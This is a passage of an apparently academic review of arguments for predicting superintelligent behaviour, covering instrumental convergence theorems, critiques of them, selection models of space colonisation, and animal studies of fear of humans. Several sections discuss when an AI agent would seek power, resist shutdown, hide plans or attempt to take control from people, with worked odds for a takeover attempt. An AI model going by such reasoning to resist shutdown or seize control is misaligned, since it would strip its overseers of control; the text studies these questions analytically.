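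| Proposition 3 | R offers a copy of S's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and perhaps more | At least as likely to choose R |
| Proposition 4 | R offers a relabelled copy with room to adjust it in any direction | More likely to choose R |

For Proposition 1, suppose S leads to diamonds and R lets the agent choose between diamonds and paperclips. An agent that prefers paperclips takes R. An agent that prefers diamonds can get them either way, so it picks at random. If half the agents prefer each, three in four take R.

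The general proof has to show that some agents want R's extra lottery. With three outcomes, each lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners are the certain outcomes. The set of lotteries available in S has no dents, because an agent can mix any two of them by tossing a coin. A straight line can therefore separate the extra lottery from all of S's. Some way of scoring the outcomes ranks every point on the extra lottery's side of that line above every point on the other side, so at least one possible agent prefers the extra lottery to everything in S. Agents with nearly the same scores also prefer it, and Tarsney's conditions give them a probability above zero.

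Proposition 2 concerns all-purpose resources such as money or energy. Suppose S gives diamonds, paperclips and trees a probability of one third each, and R lets the agent move ten percentage points of that probability from any outcome to any other. The agent takes R whatever its scores, because it can move probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. If it scores diamonds 1, paperclips 0.5 and trees 0, S is worth 0.5 to it and R is worth 0.6. It will then try for R even if the attempt might leave it with only trees, provided the chance of that is below one in six.

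Propositions 1 and 2 require R to offer the same outcomes as S, but Proposition 3 does not. Since no outcome is favoured in advance, a random agent is equally likely to prefer a set of lotteries or its relabelled copy, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make it worse. But the additions may not attract any more agents. Tarsney gives an example in which S offers diamonds with probability 1/2, paperclips with 1/3 and trees with 1/6. R offers the same lottery with diamonds and paperclips swapped, plus one that raises paperclips to 2/3 and cuts diamonds to 1/6. Agents that prefer diamonds to paperclips choose S and those with the opposite preference choose R, so the split is even. The extra lottery appeals only to agents that would have chosen R without it.

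In Proposition 4, more agents choose R than S because R lets them adjust the odds. Suppose S offers an 80% chance of diamonds and a 10% chance of each of the other two outcomes. R offers about an 80% chance of paperclips, and the agent can shift the odds a few percentage points in any direction. Most agents choose according to whether they prefer diamonds or paperclips, which splits them evenly between S and R. Those that like the two almost equally care more about being able to adjust the odds, so they choose R. Agents that much prefer diamonds still choose S, so the convergence isn't absolute.

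Tarsney uses the first two propositions to derive some of Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so it faces a single lottery. If it survived, it could still get that lottery by doing nothing, and it would usually have many others. Survival therefore gives it more power. Similarly, an agent that can gather information without giving anything up never loses a lottery, because it can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have done. The medicine agent would never turn down a radio call if it had to give up nothing for it. I. J. Good had already proved that such information never hurts an expected-utility maximiser.

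These arguments rely on idealised assumptions. Doing nothing while alive can differ from being dead, because other people may react to the agent's presence, and information usually takes time to gather. Real choices also involve trade-offs, and Tarsney admits that they rarely if ever satisfy the conditions of Propositions 1 and 2. He compares the propositions with theorems about games repeated forever, which help economists understand real games that end.

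### A choice that no measure of power can predict

Tarsney proves that the results can't be extended by giving every position a number for how much power it confers and predicting that a random agent will choose the higher number. For the case of three outcomes, he compares two options. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other two equally likely. Option B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5 and leaves the others at 1/5 each. The table gives the expected utility of each option for two kinds of agent.

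| | Agent that scores the outcomes 0, 1, 1 | Agent that scores the outcomes 1, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 1/2 |
| Option B | 4/5 | 3/5 |

An agent that likes two outcomes and dislikes one chooses A to make sure it avoids the bad one. An agent that likes only one outcome chooses B to make that outcome as probable as possible. Tarsney calls the first agent easy to please and the second hard to please.

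Suppose a measure gives A more power than B. If nearly all agents are hard to please, nearly all will choose B, even though the distribution of agents favours no particular outcome. If the measure instead gives B more power, it will be wrong about a population of easily pleased agents, who will choose A. A measure that ranks A and B equal will be wrong about both populations. So no complete ranking by power can predict what a random agent will choose in every case.

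A forecaster who knows more about the scores can still make a prediction here. If the worst outcome scores 0, the best 1 and the middle one *m*, option A is worth (1 + *m*)/2 and option B is worth 3/5 + *m*/5, so the agent chooses A when *m* is above one third. If the scores are independent and evenly spread, the agent chooses A two times in three, but this prediction comes from the assumption about the scores.

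The difficulty almost disappears when one option offers nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Suppose option C lets the agent secure any outcome with 95% probability, leaving 2.5% for each of the others. C beats B for every agent that has any preferences. It also beats A unless the middle outcome is worth more than about 95% of the best one. If scores are evenly spread, about 95% of agents would take C over A, and the share rises to 99% if C offers 99% certainty. Hard-to-please and easy-to-please agents disagree about which limited powers are worth having, but nearly all of them want almost unlimited power.

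The result matters for a system far beyond its rivals because only such a system is likely to have an option like C. How likely it is to try for control also depends on what it expects if it doesn't try. Suppose an agent scores full control at 1, a failed attempt at 0, and leaving people in charge at 0.7. An attempt is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above 70%. A system slightly more capable than people would rarely have such good odds, but one that greatly outperformed them might. If the agent instead scored leaving people in charge at 0.99, it would do so unless its chance of success was above 99%. Greater superiority therefore strengthens the prediction, but we still need to know how satisfied the agent is without control. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be relatively uninformative in a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for anything like absolute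 power.

### Agents that care how things happen

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts from random desires but finds much weaker tendencies than Bostrom describes. The main difference is that Gallow's agent can care about the path as well as the outcome, whereas in Tarsney's examples an agent that ends up with diamonds doesn't care how it got them. Gallow allows this because a machine that wants to calculate the digits of π might not want to interrupt the calculation to conquer the world. He gives every possible course of events an independent random score. The scores all have the same average, and each is equally likely to fall above or below it.

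On these assumptions, an agent making a one-off choice between two acts is equally likely to choose either, whatever they are. With three or more options, it is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act with an uncertain result is an average of several random scores, so it tends to be middling. A certain result has a single score, which can be extreme, and the best of several options usually has an extreme score. If the scores follow a bell curve and the agent chooses between two certain results and a coin toss between two others, it picks each certain result about 35% of the time and the coin toss about 30%. In a choice of three, an option's chance of being picked can't fall below 25%, however much it leaves to chance.

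This bias doesn't obviously favour anything on Bostrom's list. Gallow points out that an agent can't easily foresee what it will choose after improving its own mind, so self-improvement may leave more to chance.

He also finds a bias towards keeping the same desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it take the first prize. The agent keeps its desires in two of the three possible courses of events. If the scores of all three follow the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times in three. The result holds even if, as *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues, reason doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

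A further bias favours options that lead to more choices later. Suppose an agent is offered a hundred prizes, one a day, and taking a prize ends the game. The first prize has a 1% chance of being the best of the hundred, so the agent waits on the first day 99% of the time.

But an agent can be biased towards later choices without being biased towards survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent that may play up to ten times has eleven plans, and only one takes the safe option at the start. The plans that involve playing leave more to chance, which counts against them, but Gallow still expects an agent that commits to a plan to be much more likely to play.

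The apparent conflict with Tarsney's argument about survival arises because the two arguments treat outcomes differently. If the description of an outcome includes the choices that led to it, a living agent can never reach exactly the outcome that a dead one does. The positions then share no lotteries, so Propositions 1 and 2 don't apply. That leaves only the kind of counting that favoured the right-hand door.

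How far Gallow's results apply therefore depends on whether agents have separate preferences about every detail of how events unfold. Someone who wants as many diamonds as possible gives the same score to any two futures with equally many diamonds, so the scores of similar futures are far from independent. Such an agent behaves like Tarsney's. The Arbital article *Instrumental convergence* is about what most goals with a short description would lead to. These include "as many diamonds as possible" but not goals that could only be written down as an endless list of likes and dislikes. Most goals that people can name have short descriptions, but nobody has proved a general theorem about such goals, and which goals have short descriptions depends partly on the language used. In an online discussion of his paper, Gallow agreed that his way of spreading probabilities over desires was the place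 to object, and asked what should replace it.

Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either. The same caution applies to his own results. An agent choosing between "seize control" and "do nothing" is equally likely to do either, but if the forecaster lists a thousand acts with equally certain outcomes, the probability of seizing control falls to one in a thousand. A forecaster can therefore change the probability by describing the options in more or less detail.

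### From keeping options open to taking over

Even a proof that agents want power wouldn't show that they would take it from people. Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him, but he won't try to become one, because trying would take too much time and he would probably fail. Some people reply that a superintelligence would face smaller drawbacks. He answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who claims that its drawbacks are small is already assuming something about its desires. That is right about drawbacks such as boredom or guilt, but the chance of failure depends on the agent's abilities, and a more capable agent would fail less often.

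Thorstad argues that the theorems Turner and colleagues prove don't show that an agent would want to disempower humanity. Their measure of power is the ability to achieve goals, and an agent that wants to save the whales seeks that ability too. If an agent already wants to disempower humanity, a theorem about avoiding shutdown helps to explain why people couldn't just switch it off.

Tarsney accepts that an agent can gain his kind of power without taking any from others. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't give way, but he leaves open exactly when this would lead an agent to disempower others. People probably wouldn't defer to a machine that wanted to cover their farmland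 with computers, so a contest is plausible there, but this depends on the conflict and doesn't follow from the theorems.

Other goals can also limit how much power an agent seeks, just as Thorstad's other goals kept him from robbing a bank. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power but don't wipe out every competitor, perhaps because they give at least a little weight to the welfare of foreigners.

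Thorstad also tries to show that Turner and colleagues' method proves too much. He replaces the shutdown state in the maze with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. Either people could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second answer, which implies that we can't work out what an agent wants by counting states.

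Part of the original conclusion still holds despite this objection. A forecaster can count only the differences that agents might care about, instead of counting states. The outside world differs from shutdown in many such ways, including the number of diamonds and living whales, while the states of Dreamland differ only in their sheep. An agent with almost any goal in the outside world would still rather keep working than enter Dreamland. But the forecaster now has to know which differences matter to agents, and that knowledge has to come from outside the theorem.

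Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, questions an earlier step. He reconstructs Bostrom's argument from two premises, that an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals, and that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. On probabilistic accounts, an action promotes a goal, roughly, if it makes success more likely, while on fit-based accounts promotion depends on how well the result matches the goal. Sharadin argues that neither supports the second premise. One possible reason the probabilistic account doesn't is that an agent with a modest goal may already be almost certain to succeed, and trying to seize all the world's steel could provoke resistance and make success less likely.

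Tarsney's framework lets a forecaster avoid this objection, because it predicts the agent's choice by comparing the expected utilities of the available options and doesn't use the concept of promotion. But the forecaster then has to show that extreme resources widen the agent's set of lotteries, even after accounting for what the agent must give up and risk to get them.

Sharadin adds that philosophers have often used shared instrumental reasons to reach hopeful conclusions. On one common reading, Immanuel Kant argued that people have reason to want a world where they help one another, because anyone with limited abilities will sometimes need help, whatever their goals. John Rawls based principles of justice partly on "primary goods", which people want whatever they hope to do with their lives. Kant's argument depends on the agent's limits, so it would be weaker for a machine that no longer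 needed people's help.

### Whether real goals resemble random ones

A forecaster who uses the theorems still has to choose a probability distribution over goals. Turner and colleagues note that some of their shuffles may be more likely than others in practice, and that their counting applies when there is no prior information. People usually have some information about a machine they have built.

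Thorstad thinks this makes the counting useless for predicting what a particular agent will do. He scores helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Shuffling the scores gives a man who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that man. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of shuffles in which he commits a crime, but it doesn't make him any more dangerous. Similarly, if developers train an agent to prefer shutdown to harming people, most shuffles of its scores favour survival, but that doesn't mean the agent nearly ended up wanting to survive.

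The mistakes that training produces support part of Thorstad's case. In one experiment he cites, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began to collect keys for their own sake when keys were plentiful. Its goal was wrong but closely related to the right one, unlike a random shuffle. Thorstad expects such errors to become less frequent as systems train on a wider range of situations, and he doubts that a model trained on most areas of human knowledge would confuse keys with chests.

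But instrumental convergence doesn't require random goals. An agent that wants keys and one that wants chests both need to keep running, and a system whose goal is slightly wrong can have as much reason to resist being switched off as one whose goal is completely alien. Whether the system would act against people still depends on how much weight its goals give to what people want. Random goals almost never give this any weight, because they favour no outcome in particular, whereas training on human judgements is an attempt to make a system's goals include it.

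Training on familiar choices may not determine how a system would judge options that nobody had when it was trained. Krakovna and Kramar's assumption of partial ignorance fits this case best, since many different goals could be consistent with a system's training and still lead to very different choices among the new options. Thorstad would answer that a system with a good grasp of morality would apply its values to the new options, as a decent person does after winning a lottery. Evidence from trained systems bears on both arguments, since his depends on how a system learns and theirs on how much its training leaves undetermined. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of future systems will be close to random. He adds that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, and that it would be more useful to know how likely an agent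 is to seek power when success is doubtful and failure has serious consequences.

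## Predictions from competition and selection

A forecaster who knows nothing about agents' goals can sometimes still predict what a population of them will be like, because among many varied agents, the kinds that spread fastest come to make up most of the total. Suppose 1% of the colonies in some region double in number every century, while the other 99% increase by half. After twenty centuries the fast-growing kind makes up about three quarters of all colonies. The forecaster doesn't need to know why those colonies grow quickly, or whether anyone in them cares about growth.

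The arithmetic of selection is the same for bacteria and superintelligences. Hanson relied on it in a 1998 mathematical model of space colonisation, which he offered to people who thought nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity.

### Colonists in a hurry

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson imagined colonies that send out "seeds", possibly small machines. A seed that survives the journey lands at an "oasis", such as a star with usable matter around it, and builds a new colony that later launches its own seeds. Hanson assumed that nothing travels faster than light, that technology has stopped improving, and that whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it. He also assumed that colonists have different values and are free to act on them, and that the wave of colonisation has lasted long enough for the fastest to reach its front.

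Let *x* be the distance from one generation of colonies to the next and *T* the time between them. Let *N* be the number of seeds a colony launches and *A* the number that must set out for one to survive. Each colony then has *N*/*A* successors on average, and the front settles on the strategy that solves

maximise *x*/*T*, subject to *N*/*A* ≥ 1.

Suppose each colony at the front launches 1,000 seeds, of which ten survive. A rival colony could send its seeds farther, so that more die on the way, or launch them sooner, before it has the resources to launch as many. It would have fewer successors, but they would be ahead of everyone else's. Others could then overtake them in the same way, until only one seed per colony survived on average. A colony that sent its seeds even farther or sooner would average less than one successor, and its line would die out.

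The model also implies that colonists devote substantial resources to protecting their seeds. If a plain seed has a one-in-a-trillion chance of surviving a journey, a seed that can penetrate twice as much dust and radiation has a one-in-a-million chance, and one that can penetrate four times as much has a one-in-a-thousand chance.

Colonists who fall behind still have their ancestors' preferences, so they hurry after the front. They don't stay to collect most of a star's light, because that would return resources too slowly. Hanson concluded that a wave of colonists could have passed our region and left it quiet, with much unused matter and a few untouched places like our solar system. He suggested looking for a distant wall of activity, a shortage of the resources that support fast growth, and abandoned mines and launchers.

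Hanson's later essay, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), undermines the explanation of the quiet. He noted that a colony could leave a few settlers behind with almost no loss of speed. The settlers could fill the region fairly quickly, and what they did there would depend on arbitrary details of their ancestors' behaviour. Selection therefore allows predictions about the thin front of the wave but very few about the much larger region behind it.

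### Whether the model assumes the motives it needs

Hanson presented the paper on the Extropians mailing list, where Dan Clemmensen objected in July 1998 that it gave no support for its assumptions that a superintelligence would want to expand and that there would be more than one. He suggested that superintelligences might instead discover by introspection that they all wanted to merge, and said a superintelligence would control its own motives. Another contributor was not sure that Darwin's theory would still hold for such minds.

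Hanson replied that he assumed only that some parts of our descendants would expand, and that their strategies would vary. This answers the point about motives, because even if 999 civilisations in a thousand stay at home, the one that expands will own the colonies on distant stars. Control over motives is also not new. Hanson pointed out that cultures have long chosen what to teach their young, and selection has still had a large effect on which cultures exist today. In an earlier message, he suggested predicting future motives from both what selection favours and what creatures inherit from their ancestors. He thought greater intelligence would speed up selection among creatures that wanted to win, because they would foresee which behaviour wins and adopt it early.

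The point about numbers is harder to answer. Clemmensen argued that selection requires a population whose members copy themselves and vary, and that only the first superintelligence would matter to us. Hanson was puzzled by the idea of a single entity whose parts don't copy themselves or vary. Neither showed that the other's scenario was impossible, but if Clemmensen's is right, the model doesn't apply.

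### The empty sky

Bostrom's forecast that a superintelligence would spread outwards at a substantial fraction of the speed of light does not require a population of agents, since a single agent could have reasons to collect distant resources. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview with Kelly (1995), Vinge said the singularity might explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no other civilisations in such a large and old universe. One theory was that civilisations destroy themselves, but Vinge had come to give more weight to another, that they become so weird that "there's no way to interact with them". Bostrom rejected this explanation because he expected such civilisations to colonise space.

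Even if a civilisation's thoughts were too strange for us to understand, we might notice it blocking a star's light or giving off waste heat. By 1998 astronomers had checked 230 nearby stars like the Sun and found that surrounding matter blocked less than 1% of each star's light. Vinge's explanation works only if every civilisation, and every faction within it, is strange in a way that leaves the stars alone. Selection makes this hard to believe if civilisations are common, because a single exception could spread.

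In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) inferred from the emptiness of nearby space that any given piece of dead matter has an astronomically low chance of giving rise to life that expands and lasts. But the emptiness doesn't show which step between dead matter and expanding life is so unlikely. If life or intelligence hardly ever arises, there may be nobody to expand, and the emptiness isn't evidence against Bostrom's forecast. If many civilisations build superintelligences and none of them expands, the forecast is probably wrong.

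Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, used the fact that we see no alien civilisations to estimate how fast expanding ones travel. They assumed that advanced life must pass through several very unlikely steps. With *n* such steps, the chance of completing them all in time *t* grows as *tⁿ*, so with six steps a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Since most stars outlast the Sun, most advanced life should appear long after us. The paper's explanation for our early arrival is that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe and prevent later ones from arising.

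Such civilisations would cover large parts of our sky if they expanded slowly, but if they expanded almost as fast as light, they would reach us soon after we first saw them. The table shows this for a civilisation that starts a billion light-years away, ignoring the expansion of the universe.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Years until it arrives | Years during which we could see it coming |
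|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 billion | 1 billion |
| 75% | 1.33 billion | 330 million |
| 90% | 1.11 billion | 110 million |
| 99% | 1.01 billion | 10 million |

Hanson and colleagues concluded that expanding civilisations, if there are any, spread very fast, because we see none. We could see a civilisation expanding at 99% of light speed only during the last 1% of the time it took to reach us. If civilisations expand faster than roughly three quarters of the speed of light, observers like us are more likely to see none than to see some. Hanson's team estimated that such civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

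The model assumes that some civilisations expand, so these figures are not evidence that a superintelligence would. Hanson and colleagues support the assumption with Earth's history, in which species, cultures and organisations have tended to move into empty territory whatever their members' motives, but they admit that such tendencies are "hardly iron laws of nature". One of their results also gives some reason to doubt the forecast. If expanding civilisations grow out of quiet ones, we can expect our galaxy to have contained even one other quiet civilisation only if fewer than about one in 10,000 goes on to expand. Anyone who thinks the galaxy has held many civilisations must therefore accept that expansion is very rare, though this might be because most die out before they build anything capable of it.

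An empty sky is also weaker evidence if expansion is hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the observations suggest highly visible galactic civilisations are rare or absent, but do not rule out quiet expansion by machines. Hanson and colleagues also consider this possibility. They conclude that expansion could then be slower, and that astronomers should find many long circular arcs where the civilisations' borders cross the sky. *A Less Terrifying Universe* (2025) proposes instead that ordinary limits on technology keep civilisations from spreading and may weaken their motive for trying. If so, Bostrom's forecast would fail regardless of the system's intelligence or goals.

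### Prices that nobody can predict

Bostrom also forecast that competing superintelligences would be partly predictable from economic rationality. Human financial markets are already partly predictable in this way. Nobody can reliably say whether a large company's share price will rise or fall tomorrow, but anyone can predict that easy profits will be scarce.

Both facts come from the same competition. Suppose a share costs $100 today and everyone knows it will sell for $110 on Monday. Traders will buy it now, and their buying will push the price up until hardly any gain remains. The price already reflects whatever traders can foresee, so only news they can't foresee will move it much.

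Traders don't need to understand this process for it to work, because those who pass up profits lose ground to those who take them. The market also doesn't always reward traders who pursue their own goals sensibly. If a repeated bet pays even money and wins 60% of the time, a trader who wants the highest possible expected wealth should stake everything each time, but has only a 0.6% chance of avoiding ruin for ten rounds. A trader who stakes a fifth of their money each time will grow richer by about 2% a round in the long run. After enough rounds, the cautious traders will hold almost all the money, even though the bold ones chose correctly by their own standard. A forecaster who assumed only that the traders were rational would not have predicted this. Lawrence Blume and David Easley, whom Hanson cites, proved a result of this kind in 1992.

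Real markets do not eliminate all profit opportunities. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff reported in 2016 that 97 patterns researchers had found in share returns became 58% weaker on average after publication, but did not vanish. Competition among superintelligent traders would probably remove more of these opportunities. A person could then predict that they would not beat those traders, but not what the traders would buy. They also could not list the opportunities that had disappeared, since a superintelligence may easily profit from some that no person would ever notice.

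### What would stop selection

A singleton has no rivals, so selection does not act on it. Hanson describes a government that keeps every colonist to one standard personality for a million years. If that personality preferred slow colonisation, colonisation would be slow. He thinks a government could lose the chance to impose such control once technological progress slows. While technology near Earth is still improving, the government can send newer and better ships after anyone who disobeys, but later it can't catch colonists who have a head start. He gave "at least a 5 percent" chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants, which is a modest claim for the model.

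Rivals might also agree not to race. When Wei Dai, another member of the mailing list, raised the problem of enforcement in March 1998, Hanson answered that the resources needed to catch cheats would grow roughly exponentially with their lead, because colonists at the front already travel at the fastest speed they can sustain. An agreement would therefore have to bind everyone before they left. Superintelligences might manage this by building the enforcer into every ship. They would need a way to check one another's designs, and people have no such way to check each other.

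The remaining requirement for selection is that copies vary. In April 1998 Hanson himself wrote that it was not clear how much such entities would mutate. Differences are more likely to come from learning than from copying errors, since a standard 256-bit checksum would miss a random error only about once in 10⁷⁷ times. Two colonies ten light-years apart need twenty years to exchange a question and an answer, and in that time each may revise its concepts, and with them its goals, in a different way. A more intelligent agent would be better at preventing such changes, so greater intelligence could make selection weaker.

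Selection also needs many generations. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops between stars with settlement over very long distances, which takes few generations and leaves internal competition less time to act. Crossing 100,000 light-years in hops of ten takes 10,000 generations, over which a strategy with a 1% advantage per generation would multiply its share relative to a rival's by about 10⁴³. Over two generations, the gain would be only 2%. *Eternity in six hours* argues that the long-distance method is feasible, with launches to many destinations, including other galaxies. Hanson's 2008 essay explicitly assumes that no seed can cross a million light-years in one voyage.

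Where varied rivals spread freely for many generations, a forecaster can expect the front to advance about as fast as technology allows, with little waste there that slows it down. But the forecaster could not infer from selection what the colonists ultimately want. One colony might want to create happy people and another to make paperclips, and both could travel at the same speed as long as they devoted almost no resources to these aims until they stopped. Hanson also thinks it is hard to say much about their art or the kinds of minds they will have.

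If there is a singleton instead, forecasts have to rely on its goals and the general usefulness of resources. Tarsney expected that reasoning to be most informative about an agent with nearly absolute power, whereas selection is most informative when no agent has such power. Bostrom's forecast of rapid expansion could hold in either case, provided fast travel between stars is possible, but for a singleton it also depends on whether distant matter would serve its goals. A singleton that cared only about Earth might decide that the nearest few stars gave it all the protection it needed, and there would be no rival to take the rest.

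## Comparisons with animals, earlier centuries and conquered peoples

Models of power and selection describe agents in general, but many writers argue from particular cases instead. They compare people facing a superintelligence with goldfish or ants facing people, with someone from the Middle Ages looking at the present, or with the Aztecs watching the Spanish arrive. Some also compare the engineers who train an AI with evolution, which produced human minds.

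### Goldfish, chimpanzees and people

In 1993 Vinge wrote that people were entering a regime as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. In a 1998 message that Hanson passed on, Vinge likened the change to the gap between a chimpanzee and a person, and half-jokingly suggested a goldfish in place of the chimpanzee. He also compared it to a four-cell embryo becoming a child. One could call the child an enhanced embryo, but Vinge thought the change was too large for that description.

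A goldfish can live with its owner for years without learning what a mortgage is. If a superintelligence were as far beyond people as people are beyond goldfish, people could watch it act without ever knowing what it was doing.

Hanson's reply, that goldfish lack abstract thought and people have it, rests on a similar distinction in theories of language, logic and computation. A pocket calculator performs a few fixed operations, while even a slow general-purpose computer can run any program that fits in its memory. Goldfish are like the calculator, and people became like the computer when they acquired language. Hanson allowed that understanding the strongest new minds might require concepts nobody has yet developed, but he saw little reason to think those concepts could not be explained to people. He pointed to how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after a few years of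 serious work.

This argument works better against the goldfish comparison than against the chimpanzee one. Chimpanzees can learn numerals and some symbols, so they have some abstract thought, but no one has taught one to understand a mortgage either. A chimpanzee also cannot notice what it lacks, and people might be equally unable to notice a further step above human thought, if there is one.

### Whether people could understand anything, given an explanation

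Damien Sullivan, another contributor to the 1998 discussion, saw no evidence of a further step. A universal computer can imitate any other computer, so extra speed and memory let it solve problems faster and handle larger ones, but don't add a new kind of computation. Sullivan thought that many people can act as universal computers. He pictured all truths as a square and human knowledge as a tree branching inside it. A superintelligence might find every known branch obvious and quickly grow several more, but these would lie inside the same square, and a person with enough time could probably follow them. He compared the gap to that between two computers with different amounts of memory. He thought it was a matter of faith to believe that a much more serious gap, like the one between a computer and a wristwatch, separates us from something above us, though he admitted that he might never know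 if he was wrong.

The physicist David Deutsch defends a similar view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that any being can explain, given enough time, and machines to make up for their limited speed and memory. He thinks denying this means accepting that part of the world has no explanation, which he regards as an appeal to the supernatural.

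The philosopher Colin McGinn argued the opposite in a 1989 paper on the mind–body problem. He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to grasp that property. A monkey's mind is closed to the property of being an electron, though electrons exist. Human minds also evolved with particular strengths and weaknesses, so McGinn expected them to be closed to something, and he suggested that this includes whatever in the brain produces consciousness. The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that a monkey can't even understand a question about electrons, while people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. His reply doesn't cover questions that nobody can ask, and neither side can give an example of one.

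The theory of computation doesn't settle the dispute either. Universality implies that a person could in principle work out any answer that a computer could. But a person who worked through Deep Blue's program with pen and paper would eventually arrive at its moves without any idea why they were good. Whether a person could also understand such answers depends on what understanding requires, and no theorem establishes that.

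A forecaster has to work within a lifetime, which is a much tighter limit. A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would read about 2.2 billion words in fifty years. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to prove that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured red or blue so that no three of the same colour satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*², but the numbers up to 7,825 can't. The proof took up 200 terabytes, and ordinary text of that length would take about 15,000 such lifetimes to read. Mathematicians can understand what the proof established and can trust it because a much simpler program checked it, but nobody has a short explanation of why the colouring fails at 7,825.

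Human memory is another limit, because people can keep only about four separate items in mind at once. They understand complicated things by writing them down and dividing them into parts, but Sullivan accepted that some ideas might have too many parts for us to hold. Hanson answered that groups already understand things that none of their members do. Sullivan made the same point in a message included in the posts by Finney and colleagues, noting that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747. But a group takes time to divide up the work and share its results. If a committee needed ten years to understand a plan that a superintelligence could carry out in a week, it would understand the plan too late to make a forecast.

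Both Hanson and Deutsch also assume that someone supplies the explanation. Researchers have taught chess grandmasters some concepts from the program AlphaZero, which had no reason to hide them. A superintelligence that expected people to interfere with its plans would have a reason to hide them, and no one else could explain them.

However, forecasters may not need to understand everything. A monkey that cannot understand electrons can still learn that pressing a switch turns on a lamp. Prediction depends on whether a mind can form a useful rule about something it doesn't understand, and animals have had a lot of practice forming such rules about people.

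### What animals predict about people

Some writers say that people could no more understand a superintelligence than an insect can understand human society. Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropians mailing list, pointed out in 1998 that insects probably don't understand anything in our sense. He suggested a test that an insect could pass, which is whether its simple model of the world predicts human behaviour in the model's own terms. A butterfly's model includes large animals that might be dangerous. People sometimes try to catch butterflies, so a butterfly that avoids them has made a good prediction. Lice, fleas and cockroaches do well around people without predicting most of what people do. Finney concluded that we might likewise predict some simple things about minds far beyond ours.

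Zoologists have since tested how larger animals respond to people. Zanette, Frizzelle and colleagues (2023), in *Fear of the human 'super predator' pervades the South African savanna*, placed a camera and a loudspeaker at each of 21 waterholes in the Greater Kruger National Park for six weeks of the dry season. When an animal triggered the camera, the loudspeaker played ten seconds of people talking calmly in local languages, lions snarling and growling, dogs barking, gunshots or, as a harmless comparison, birds. All the sounds were equally loud and came from about ten metres away. The cameras recorded 4,238 separate trials.

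Animals were twice as likely to run from human voices as from the sound of lions, and they left the waterholes 40% faster. Of the 19 species or groups of species in the analysis, 18 either ran more often or left sooner when they heard people. The difference was statistically significant for nine of them individually, including giraffes, leopards, zebras and rhinoceroses. Elephants ran more often when they heard lions, but much of this running was defensive. They bunched together and several times charged the loudspeaker. When they heard people, they never did this and left the water sooner.

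Barking dogs and gunshots frightened the animals no more than lions did. Zanette and colleagues infer that the animals recognise people as the real danger. The animals could not work out how a rifle functions, but they correctly expected humans to be dangerous. *Fear of the human 'super predator' in native marsupials and introduced deer* reports that in similar experiments outside the Kruger, animals were typically 2.1 times as likely to flee, or to flee faster, from human voices as from the local predator, with figures ranging from 1.4 to 5.0.

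The expectation is crude, because most people who speak near a Kruger waterhole are probably tourists, but animals seem able to refine it over time. *Are Human Super-Predators Always Super-Scary?* (Dsouza, Shanker and Thaker, 2025) combined 44 studies of 38 species, leaving out immediate flight to look at lasting changes in behaviour. Where people hunted or fished, animals became more watchful by about 1.1 standard deviations (a unit based on how much animals normally vary) and fed less by about 1.2, though the true fall in feeding could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 2.3. Around tourists and hikers, animals were also more watchful but didn't clearly feed less. Near roads and settlements, they were less watchful than elsewhere.

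These results support Finney's claim that a mind can predict something about a far more capable one. They also suggest how animals come to make such predictions. People have hunted on the African savanna for a very long time, so the animals there have had many chances to learn wariness, or to inherit it because less wary animals died. When Charles Darwin visited the Galápagos Islands in 1835, the birds there had little experience of people, and he pushed a hawk off a branch with the muzzle of his gun. Steller's sea cow, a huge and slow relative of the manatee, showed so little fear that hunters had wiped it out by 1768, 27 years after a scientist first described it. People facing the first superintelligence would similarly lack experience of one.

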